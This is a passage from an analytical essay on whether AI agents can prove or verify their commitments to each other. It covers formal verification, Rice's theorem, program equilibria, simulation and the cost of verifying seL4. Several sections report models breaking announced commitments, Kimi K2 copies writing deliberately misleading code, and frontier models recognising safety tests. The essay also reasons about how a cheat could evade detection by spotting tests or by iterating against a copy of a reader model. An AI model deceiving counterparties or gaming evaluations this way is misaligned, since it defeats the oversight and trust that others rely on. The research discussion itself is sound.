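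*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers a way round part of this. The agent must attach to every action a proof that the action keeps to a formal contract. A trusted program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, it may send the passport only to the consulate, and every hotel it books must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. No formula captures whether a hotel suits a family, so the two sides choose an AI model and a prompt at the outset and agree to treat the model's rating as the truth. The agent can then prove that a hotel has the required rating.

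This makes the clause provable, but only by leaving the difficult judgement to a neural network that nobody has proved anything about. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that it takes substantial work to write a contract that captures what the parties want. They expect reviewed templates to help with recurring business such as payments and bookings, which seems reasonable. The consultant's report would be much harder to capture in a contract.

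### Size, weights and constant change

Even a well-specified program may be too large to verify. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and Linux has about 40 million. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from limited data that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length, and advises most projects to stay well below 500,000 lines. That advice assumed AI would speed up the work by three to ten times over the next few years. This assumption may be too cautious, at least for mathematics, because AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in Duclaux and colleagues' two-month project.

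A frontier agent contains a modest amount of ordinary code, but its weights are a different kind of problem. Programmers divide code into parts with separate purposes, so a verifier can prove something about each part and combine the results, but training doesn't divide the weights this way. Hatfield-Dodds calls weights "completely intractable to reason about" and says that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle.

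A verifier also cannot simplify the arithmetic by assuming that the computer works with exact numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. A proof that assumed exact numbers would give 1. Hatfield-Dodds considers conclusions reached this way irrelevant to the real system.

Supporters of verification concede some of this. Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and hopes that AI can find compact certificates that are easier to check. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeepers". It has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification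 tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

The stated reasons for the pivot only partly support reading it as a retreat, as a sceptic might. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, explains that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills without special funding. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, a political rather than technical setback.

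In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests that an AI system could avoid proving things about its weights by writing out what it has learned as ordinary code and proving that code correct. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to extract a larger share of their knowledge this way. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so systems restricted to such software would lose out to their competitors. This is a serious objection to replacing the whole network, but it matters less for a commitment, because an agent can keep its negotiating skill in the weights and put only the promised rule in code.

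Frontier systems also change quickly, which makes proofs hard to maintain. Any new feature in a verified program needs its own proof and may break the old ones. Developers replace frontier models several times a year, and a proof about one set of weights may not hold for the next. The design of Ciliberto and colleagues has a clear advantage here because its guarantee holds for every agent behind the Airlock, including a malicious one, so the owner can replace the model without a new proof. The parties still have to re-examine the Airlock or the agent's tools if those change.

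### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some sceptics argue that verification is impossible in principle, usually citing a theorem that the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns the behaviour of programs, meaning which output, if any, a program gives for each input. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

> For any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

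"Never pays before delivery" is such a property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because it concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting lines.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give the intuition with a program built to fool the verifier. Applied to a commitment, it looks like this:

```
Contrary:
    run the verifier on Contrary's own source code
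    if the verifier answers "keeps the rule", break the rule
    otherwise, keep the rule
```

A program can obtain its own source code, so someone could write a program, Contrary, that runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier reports. If the verifier reports that Contrary keeps the rule, Contrary breaks it, and vice versa. The verifier must therefore give a wrong answer about Contrary or never answer. The same construction works against any verifier meant to handle every program.

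*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) builds a much larger argument on this result. It concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely (recognising every safe system) and tractably all at once. For systems that modify themselves, it argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. It also argues that a second AI supervising the first would not solve the problem, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would itself need verifying.

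All of this depends on the words "for every program". An agent deciding whether to cooperate does not need a verifier that can classify every program, because it can refuse to deal with programs it can't classify. DupocBot does this. It gives up completeness, so it defects against some programs that would have cooperated. Contrary is no threat to such an agent, because the agent would find no proof that Contrary keeps the rule and would refuse to deal with it.

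An agent can also come with its own proof, and Rice's theorem doesn't limit checking one. Melo and colleagues accept that no method can sort arbitrary AI systems into aligned and misaligned, but they note that engineers can start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them in ways that provably preserve it, producing an endless supply of verified systems. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified at a given moment, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

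For neural networks, the main obstacle is the amount of computation rather than the theorem. Melo and colleagues explain that an ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations and always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier could in principle try all 2ᴸ of them, but a message of only 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, already gives about 10³⁰¹ cases. An agent that runs a network in a loop might never stop, but with a limit on the number of steps, a computer could in principle check it too. Better methods might reduce the computation needed.

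The argument about self-modification has a similar weakness when applied to commitments. Gumbau Mezquita holds that a system's safety can be certified to persist automatically only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. But a counterparty wants assurance about one rule, and if fixed code enforces that rule, everything else about the agent can keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the measures that give up some generality, speed or exactness, but an agent that gives up the ability to pay early loses very little generality.

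The part of the argument that still holds is a limit on verifying unfamiliar agents. No agent will ever be able to judge all code correctly, so proof can support cooperation only among agents whose developers made them provable. Today's frontier models were not designed for this.

### Why an agent might refuse to be read

Agents that could verify each other might still choose not to. Dickson argues that a customer dealing with an AI system over the internet cannot tell whether a proof describes the system at the other end. Checking this would require continuous inspection of hardware, source code and designs, and Dickson doubts that frontier AI companies would agree to it. Inspection would expose trade secrets and possible security holes. A buyer's agent has another reason to refuse, because its code or instructions may reveal the highest price it would pay.

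*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example in which two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division but does not know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong Country 2 will fight. Both would do better if inspectors could confirm Country 2's strength. However, Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would learn where it is.

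Suppose Country 1 would gain one unit from a sneak attack on the right place and lose two from an attack on the wrong place. While it has to guess, it would lose half a unit on average by attacking, so it holds back. An inspection would show it where to strike, so Country 2 refuses the inspection, and the war goes ahead even though full disclosure was possible.

As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals its private information only if the other side's device will do the same and then carry out the agreed actions. Country 2 can safely reveal its weak point to a device bound not to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices the players can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it.

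The devices must be readable, though, and a program's source code may reveal the information it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest writing agents in modules, so that an agent can show the code for its strategy without revealing the code that holds its secrets. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't.

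Later proposals require even less disclosure about the agent. In the travel example, the family sees a log of actions but not the agency's agent or its reasoning. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short certificate to an action to prove that it meets an agreed policy. If necessary, the certificate can use a zero-knowledge proof to keep the private inputs hidden. A company could use either method without publishing its weights or negotiating limits.

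Secrecy is a weak objection when the commitment is in a separate piece of code or in a check on each action, but a much stronger one when the commitment is a learned habit, because then there is no separate part to show. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that commitments may be implicit in a network's weights, and that independently trained agents may then be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

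### Which of the arguments evidence could overturn

The argument from size is empirical, and a proof covering a program of several million lines would refute it. The argument from change is also empirical, and would fail if developers kept proofs up to date through frequent releases with a manageable amount of work. The claim that weights have no structure a proof can use describes current networks and methods, and one useful theorem about how a frontier model behaves across a wide range of inputs would count heavily against it. Whether companies will disclose enough for verification depends on what they stand to gain, and what they disclose will show whether the sceptics are right on this point.

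The argument about specifications is partly empirical. Experience will show how much business fits into reviewed templates, but a proof can never cover a requirement that the parties did not state. Dickson's distinction between symbols and the world is also permanent, although better models and sensors could narrow the gap for a particular promise. No evidence can overturn Rice's theorem, but it does not prevent agents from dealing only with those that can prove what they promise.

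## The case for cooperating on less than a full proof

The sceptics mostly doubt that a proof could ever cover a whole frontier agent. The third position is that agents seldom need one. People deal with strangers every day without proof of how they will behave, because a cheat runs a fair risk of getting caught. Two AI agents could similarly rely on evidence that makes betrayal not worth the risk, or on a small piece of proved code between an unproved model and the world.

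### How good the evidence has to be

Suppose agent B examines agent A before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates unless it finds signs that A will defect. With the payoffs used so far, an honest A gets 2, while a cheating A gets 0 if B catches it and 3 if B doesn't. If B catches cheats with probability d, a cheating A gets 3(1 − d) on average, which is no more than 2 when d is at least 1/3. B can therefore miss almost two out of three cheats and still leave A with no reason to cheat.

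False alarms raise the detection probability d needed to deter cheating. If B wrongly suspects an honest A with probability f, and A cooperates regardless, A gets 2 with probability 1 − f and −1 with probability f, or 2 − 3f on average. A then does at least as well by being honest only if d − f is at least 1/3. In this table, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, and the other agent's cooperation always raises it by 3, so A's honesty must raise the probability that B cooperates by at least 1/3. A test that flags 60% of cheats and 40% of honest agents does not deter cheating, because d − f is only 0.2.

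B's test gives A a reason to be honest, but it gives B no reason to cooperate, because B would gain a point by defecting even if it were certain that A would cooperate. A therefore has to examine B as well, and each must know that the other's decision depends on the result.

The threshold also rises with the gain from cheating. If undetected cheating yielded 100 instead of 3, B would have to catch 98% of cheats. So evidence that is good enough for an order of office paper may be too weak for a transfer of a company's savings.

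### A proved layer around an unproved model

Some cooperation problems involve no temptation to cheat. In a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. The game in the table becomes a Stag Hunt if a defector who meets a cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 3. Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then gives A 2p − (1 − p) on average and defecting gives 1.5p, so A should cooperate only if p is at least 2/3. Two agents that cannot inspect each other may both defect out of caution, although neither wants to exploit the other.

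*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, ICML 2026) addresses this with a wrapper, a program through which every agent has to act. Each agent makes a binding attestation that it will cooperate or defect. Ondras proves in Lean that attesting cooperation then weakly dominates attesting defection, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, this holds if the wrapper lets the agents cooperate only when all of them have attested cooperation, and otherwise makes them all defect.

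| | B attests cooperation | B attests defection |
|---|---|---|
| A attests cooperation | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A attests defection | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If B attests defection, A gets 0 whatever A attests. If B attests cooperation, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 otherwise. A no longer has to be two-thirds sure that B will cooperate, because the wrapper removes the outcome in which A cooperates alone and gets −1. Both agents attesting defection is still an equilibrium, since neither can change the result alone, but both do better when both attest cooperation. Ondras proves the theorem for any number of players and for games in which the players' payoffs differ.

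Under this rule the table would be the same for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents would have more reason to lie. In a Stag Hunt, an agent that expects cooperation wants to cooperate, so it has little to gain from a false attestation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same agent would get 3 by attesting cooperation and then bypassing the wrapper.

The theorem assumes a truthful oracle, meaning a source of answers whose inner workings the proof does not examine. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which describes a closely matching development, names a single trust assumption, that an external attestation faithfully reflects what the agent intends. In both papers, the assumption is an explicit condition in the Lean code, with one example of an oracle that meets it and one that does not. Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation, a signed statement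 from a machine about the software it is running, might help to supply such an oracle. The Lean proof therefore covers only the easier half of the problem, which is what follows once the agents' statements are honest.

Language models often break their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, a model planned in private, announced an action, and then acted. Where deception was most common, models had already planned in private to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could be honest throughout one game and almost always break its word in another, so a clean record in one kind of deal may be a poor guide to behavior in another. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others did not. An oracle that only passed on what agents say would fail Ondras's condition.

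*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does not require the model to be honest. It proves properties of the ordinary code through which a model acts. It too treats the model as an oracle, but one that may request any action, so the proof must show that the code enforces its policy whatever the model requests. The guarantee therefore holds even for a malicious model, as with the Airlock in the travel example. The method works only for rules about things the code handles, namely the requested actions, their details and whatever the code keeps track of.

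The gatekeeper in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was a more ambitious version of the same idea. ARIA describes it as an AI system "tasked with understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents", built from scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs. It could in principle judge what an action would do to, for example, a power grid, as well as whether the action breaks a fixed rule. The programme has since changed course, but Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps a related design for physical systems. It combines a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it, and a backup controller, and the programme would certify the behaviour of the three together.

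This design is attractive because the main controller can be a neural network that nobody can prove anything about. If the monitor hands control to the backup whenever the network's next move could lead to a state the backup could not recover from, it is enough to have a proof about the monitor and the backup, which can both be much simpler than the network.

This works well for promises not to do something. If an agent has promised never to spend more than €2,000, the layer can refuse any payment that would exceed that limit. If it has promised a competent market report by Friday, the layer can block a bad report, but that leaves the client with no report. The layer could instead hold a deposit and pay it to the client if nothing arrives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a defector is sure to lose a deposit larger than 1, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other agent does. But the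 layer would have to recognise a defection, which for a market report means judging whether the work was competent.

### Running the other agent

An agent could also find out what its counterparty will do by running it, provided that something stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem with a small random chance of cooperating outright. With a chance of 5%, the program is:

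```
with probability 5%, cooperate
otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy what it does
```

When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain has 20 runs on average, and fewer than one chain in a hundred goes past 100 runs. The last run cooperates without simulating anything, and each earlier run copies the result of the run it simulated. Both programs therefore cooperate every time without proving anything.

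Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. For this program, the previous move comes from a simulated round.

Unlike DupocBot, this program can lose a little, because it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. It loses 0.05 on average, and DefectBot gains 0.15. Still, an opponent does best by cooperating. For each percentage point an opponent cuts from its cooperation, it saves 0.01 but loses almost 0.03, because the program copies it 95% of the time. Two copies therefore form a program equilibrium. The occasional unconditional cooperation complicates dealings with other designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a version of PrudentBot that requires only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability, since a stricter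 test would exclude Oesterheld's program.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that an agent can run a large neural network even when it cannot prove anything about that network. Simulation also gives the same result for programs that behave the same way, so adding a comment to a program's code, which defeats CliqueBot, makes no difference.

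With three players, the original program may never finish. Each run would have to simulate two opponents, so with a 5% chance of stopping it would start 1.9 new runs on average, and ten levels down there would be about 600 runs. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always help. If A sees B defect in a simulation, A cannot tell whether B is cheating or is punishing C for defecting one level further down, so A does not know which of them to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes in advance how many levels there will be, and each simulated program receives it with some of the first numbers removed, so every branch eventually stops. Simulation can then support essentially every outcome that leaves each player better off than under punishment by the others. Simulation without shared random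 numbers provably cannot support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

For frontier agents, 20 runs of a negotiation would be expensive but possible. Raising the chance of stopping to 20% would cut the average to five runs, but DefectBot would then gain 0.6 from exploitation instead of 0.15. Each side would also need a working copy of the other, including its weights and instructions, which companies are unlikely to hand over. The copies could meet in a sealed environment of the kind DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest. It would be harder to ensure that each copy behaves as the original will.

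### Cooperating with similar agents

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), an agent learns a single number about its opponent, which measures how differently the two of them make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator might supply this number. The paper's worked example uses the same payoffs as here with 1 added to each, which doesn't affect any of the comparisons.

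Each player submits a threshold, and that player's agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than the threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the observed difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate.

Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect sometimes. The gap is now 0.1. A cooperates if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, and B cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9. A's defections raise its payoff by 0.2, but B's defections lower it by 0.3, so A's payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. Raising the threshold doesn't help A either, because B then defects more often while A keeps cooperating. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to use a threshold of 1, even though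 neither has read any of the other's code.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that agents that see only one number, a suitable measure of how much they differ, can sustain every cooperative outcome that agents with full access to each other's code can. But when they started two neural networks from random settings and let each adapt to the other, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. Networks that had first practised cooperating with copies of themselves, and defecting against randomly generated opponents, reached partial cooperation.

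Language models already respond to similarity scores, though not always sensibly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100%.

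These models had a weaker reason to cooperate than the agents with thresholds. When an agent with a threshold becomes more inclined to defect, the score its opponent sees changes. The models' score was fixed before they chose, so a model that cooperates has to treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar model will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that it had no control over the other agent, and so it defected.

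Kundu and colleagues also told models what the score was based on. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly identified such a score as meaningless, but they too sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. An opponent could exploit agents like these by inventing a score. Similarity is useful evidence only if it tracks the decision in question and is hard to fake.

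### When partial information is worth nothing

Duclaux and colleagues give a general model of partial transparency, in which an agent has only some information about another's program. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A fixed rule determines this belief from the opponent's actual program. The model reduces to a game where programs read each other's code if the rule always identifies the actual program with certainty, and to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if it gives the same belief about every program. Between these extremes, an agent might know how its opponent answered some test questions, or which company trained it.

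Programs can be adapted to such beliefs. A cautious DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, say 80%. Unlike the original DupocBot, which was impossible to exploit, this version can cooperate with a defector that happens to resemble cooperative programs.

Information can also be plentiful and useless. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that looks exactly the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, as long as each player submits a single program and doesn't choose one at random. The argument is short:

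1. Suppose A and B have submitted programs that are in equilibrium, and that B's program ends up taking some action b.
2. Let x be A's best reply to b in the ordinary game.
3. A has a program that looks to B just like its present one but plays x. If A switched to it, B's program would receive the same belief as before and would still play b.
4. Since the programs are in equilibrium, A cannot gain by switching. A's present action must therefore already be as good a reply to b as x is.
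5. The same holds for B, so each action is a best reply to the other, which is what an equilibrium of the ordinary game means.

Conversely, any equilibrium of the ordinary game remains one, because the players can submit programs that ignore their beliefs and play it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. B may know who built A, what data A was trained on and how A answered a thousand questions, but this knowledge gives A no reason to cooperate if A could defect without changing any of these facts. In the earlier calculation, B would flag cheats as often as honest agents, so d − f would be 0.

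The theorem does not cover cases in which some deviations are visible. Duclaux and colleagues simulated these cases with their eight programs and the payoffs used here. Each program received a signal about its opponent's identity, which they made noisy in two ways. One kind of noise made a program likely to mistake its opponent for programs that behave similarly, and the other made it likely to mistake its opponent for programs with similar code. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and raised it from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point.

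Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs relied on behavioural signals and required 80% confidence to cooperate, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, cooperation began at 14% transparency with behavioural signals and at 7% with code-based signals. When they required certainty, cooperation required full transparency.

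These figures are encouraging because cooperation didn't always need near-complete information, but they can't be applied to real agents. Each program only had to distinguish its opponent from seven others on a list known in advance, whereas the developer of a real agent can write a new program designed to look trustworthy. Two of the pairings also depend on the unsolved problem about proving that a search has failed. The figures are based on the assumption that such proofs don't fit the budget. When the proofs were assumed to fit, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold.

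### Language models as readers of programs

If imperfect evidence is enough for agents to cooperate, a language model might read its opponent's program and judge what it will do. Earlier attempts to have programs analyse one another went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which such analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Filan (2026), in *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, describes a later tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's text for a string that signalled cooperation. As far as Oesterheld remembers, the winner of an early tournament contained the words that other programs were searching for and defected anyway.

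Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models read code better than this. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the programs to get the correct answers. To keep models from guessing based on names such as "TitForTat", they removed the comments, then disguised the strategy names, then replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

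The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names disguised and 84% of the time with every name replaced. Reasoning step by step helped a lot, raising the accuracy of Mistral Small, a weaker model, from 40% to 80% on the original code. Programs that behaved randomly were harder to judge. All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

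If the errors fell evenly, a reader with 88% accuracy would flag 88% of cheating programs and 12% of honest ones, a difference of 76 percentage points, when the calculation requires only 33. That margin may not hold against a real cheat, because nobody wrote these 239 programs to deceive a language model. A cheat would look for code that the reader gets wrong, and could try thousands of versions against a copy of the reader before choosing one. The test also involved only one opponent, whereas a counterparty needs to know how the program will treat it in particular.

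In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs for each other to read. They instructed some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which each of two players on a grid gains by picking up coins but hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each pair played ten matches, and before writing a new program, each copy saw the code its opponent had used in the previous match.

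The deceptive copies tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not score much better than them. They were also the only copies to write misleading code with any frequency. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest copies and populations of deceptive copies were both stable.

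The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and afterwards relied mainly on the history of play, while the models adapted their next program to what they had seen. Each match also lasted ten rounds, which allows tit-for-tat reciprocity. So although the experiment shows that language models can write workable strategies when opponents can read their code, it gives little evidence that reading code alone would sustain cooperation in a single encounter.

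*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* later replaced code with ordinary prose. People or other systems write the strategies, and a language model reads both and decides what each would do given the other. The paper reports that the same reasoning that leads to defection against an opponent whose policy is hidden leads to conditional cooperation with one whose policy is readable. Prose can express commitments that are hard to put into code, such as "split the money fairly if the other side would". But the outcome depends on how the model interprets the words, so both sides have to trust the same model.

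### An agent that recognises the test

Simulation, similarity scores and test questions all rely on using observations of an agent in one setting to infer what it will do in another. Duclaux and colleagues note that if B sees only how A behaves on a set of test inputs, A can deviate on every other input without being detected. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the agent cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. Evaluators have repeatedly found frontier models remarking during safety tests that they are probably being tested.

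Tests can deter cheating even if agents sometimes recognise them. Suppose a cheat behaves well when it recognises a test and is always caught when it doesn't. With one test and no false alarms, cheating is worthwhile if the agent recognises tests more than two-thirds of the time. With several tests, the agent has to recognise all of them to avoid being caught. An agent that recognises each test 90% of the time would get through four tests about 66% of the time, just low enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, and through twenty tests only 12% of the time.

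That calculation assumes that the agent's chances of recognising each test are independent. If every test has the same giveaway, such as no real money moving, an agent that recognises one will recognise them all, and further tests add nothing. More capable agents will presumably be better at spotting such giveaways.

Simulation avoids the problem in theory. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a program cannot tell whether it is being simulated, because in both the simulation and the real game it receives only the other programs and a sequence of random numbers. A frontier agent receives far more, including dates, messages from its owner and web search results. A convincing simulation would have to reproduce all of this, and the agent could check some of it against the outside world.

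This objection applies much less to a proved layer, because the layer runs during the real transaction and blocks the forbidden action whether or not the model thinks it is being watched. But the layer constrains only what passes through it, and the agents still need a full proof of its code.

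## What proofs written by people have cost to build and maintain

The fullest record of what it costs to prove working code correct comes from the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Researchers in Sydney finished the first proof about seL4 in 2009, and they and their successors have extended and repaired the proof since. A layer of code that enforces an AI agent's commitments would do a similar job on a smaller scale, so seL4's history is a reasonable guide to what such a layer would cost if people wrote the proof by hand.

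### What the seL4 team proved

When the team finished the first proof, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C but not the assembly or the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel.

The team proved functional correctness, meaning that the kernel does only what its specification allows. A 4,900-line abstract specification describes what each operation does. A more detailed design, which the team translated automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team first proved that the design does only what the abstract specification allows, and then that the C code does only what the design allows, so the C code also keeps to the abstract specification.

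If its assumptions hold, such a theorem rules out whole classes of mistakes in the kernel, including buffer overflows, memory leaks and undefined behaviour, as Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*. The proof at first assumed that the C compiler was correct. The team later spent about two person-years checking the compiled machine code against the C code, which removed that assumption. The proofs still assume that some other parts are correct, including the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

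The team then proved two security properties. Integrity means that a program cannot change data it has no permission to write, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information it has no permission to read. The confidentiality theorem does not cover what a program might infer from how long operations take, because the mathematical model of the kernel leaves out time.

Verification also improved the kernel. Testing and student projects had turned up 16 bugs in the C code before verification began, and verification turned up another 144. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first half of the proof led to some 500 changes in the two specifications. About half of these corrected mistakes in the design, and the rest only made the proof easier. Agent developers should expect to make similar changes, because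 a program written without proof in mind will probably have to change before anyone can prove much about it.

### Where the work went

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort in person-years.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| General tools, libraries and frameworks for the proof | 9 |
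| Writing the abstract specification and setting up the design | 0.5 |
| Proving that the design follows the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code follows the design | 3 |
| Later: integrity | 0.6 |
| Later: confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Later: checking the machine code against the C code | 2 |

The proof about the kernel itself took 11 person-years, five times the effort of writing the kernel. Including the tools and specifications, the first verification took 20.5 person-years. Other projects can reuse the tools, and the team estimated that it could verify a second, similar kernel in about 6 person-years.

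People quote several other figures for the same project, mostly because they count different things. Klein gives a total of 25 person-years, which includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and about 12 for the kernel proof. Sources also disagree about the proof's size. Many accounts give 200,000 lines, and Trustworthy Systems describes all of them as manually written. Gernot Heiser, one of the computer scientists behind seL4, says this is wrong in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on the blog microkerneldude. He says that people wrote 165,000 lines and that the 200,000 figure includes proofs generated by software. Heiser's figure seems safer because he also explains the larger one.

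One widely repeated comparison rested on a typing error. Heiser's 2009 slides put the cost of certifying a kernel of this size by conventional means at $87 million, against $6 million for the seL4 project. The larger figure relied on a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code, which the team's first paper had misprinted as $10,000. The correct rate gives $8.7 million. The 2014 paper corrects the mistake and puts seL4's cost at $362 per line. The proof was still cheaper than conventional certification, but by much less than the slides suggested.

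The figures for the security properties matter most for agents that make promises. The team proved integrity in 7.4 person-months, which it estimates is about a tenth of what a direct proof about the C code would have taken. It could work on the short abstract specification because, given functional correctness, any integrity result proved there automatically holds for the code too.

Confidentiality took more than five times as long, because it does not carry over in this way. Suppose a specification lets the kernel run either of two programs next. Code that chose between them according to a secret would obey the specification and still leak the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs to match. This took 18.5 person-months, not counting the time spent on confidentiality itself. Even so, the team estimates that a direct proof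 about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

### What the proof-to-code ratio leaves out

*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, mentions other substantial systems that have been verified, such as the commercial C compiler CompCert, the distributed system IronFleet and a file system that survives crashes. People often compare such projects by their proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of code. In a table that Heiser took from a peer-reviewed paper, the ratio is 20 for seL4 and between 5 and 15 for the later systems. By this measure, verification seems to have become more efficient.

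Heiser argues that the ratio of proof to code means very little, using the example of a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. If the proof had to show only that the function returns a list of the right length in increasing order, a function that ignored the numbers in its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If every number in the result also had to appear in the input, the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also say that each number appears equally often in both lists. The same sorting code meets all three specifications, but the proof grows with each condition. A low ratio may therefore mean that a team worked efficiently or that it proved less.

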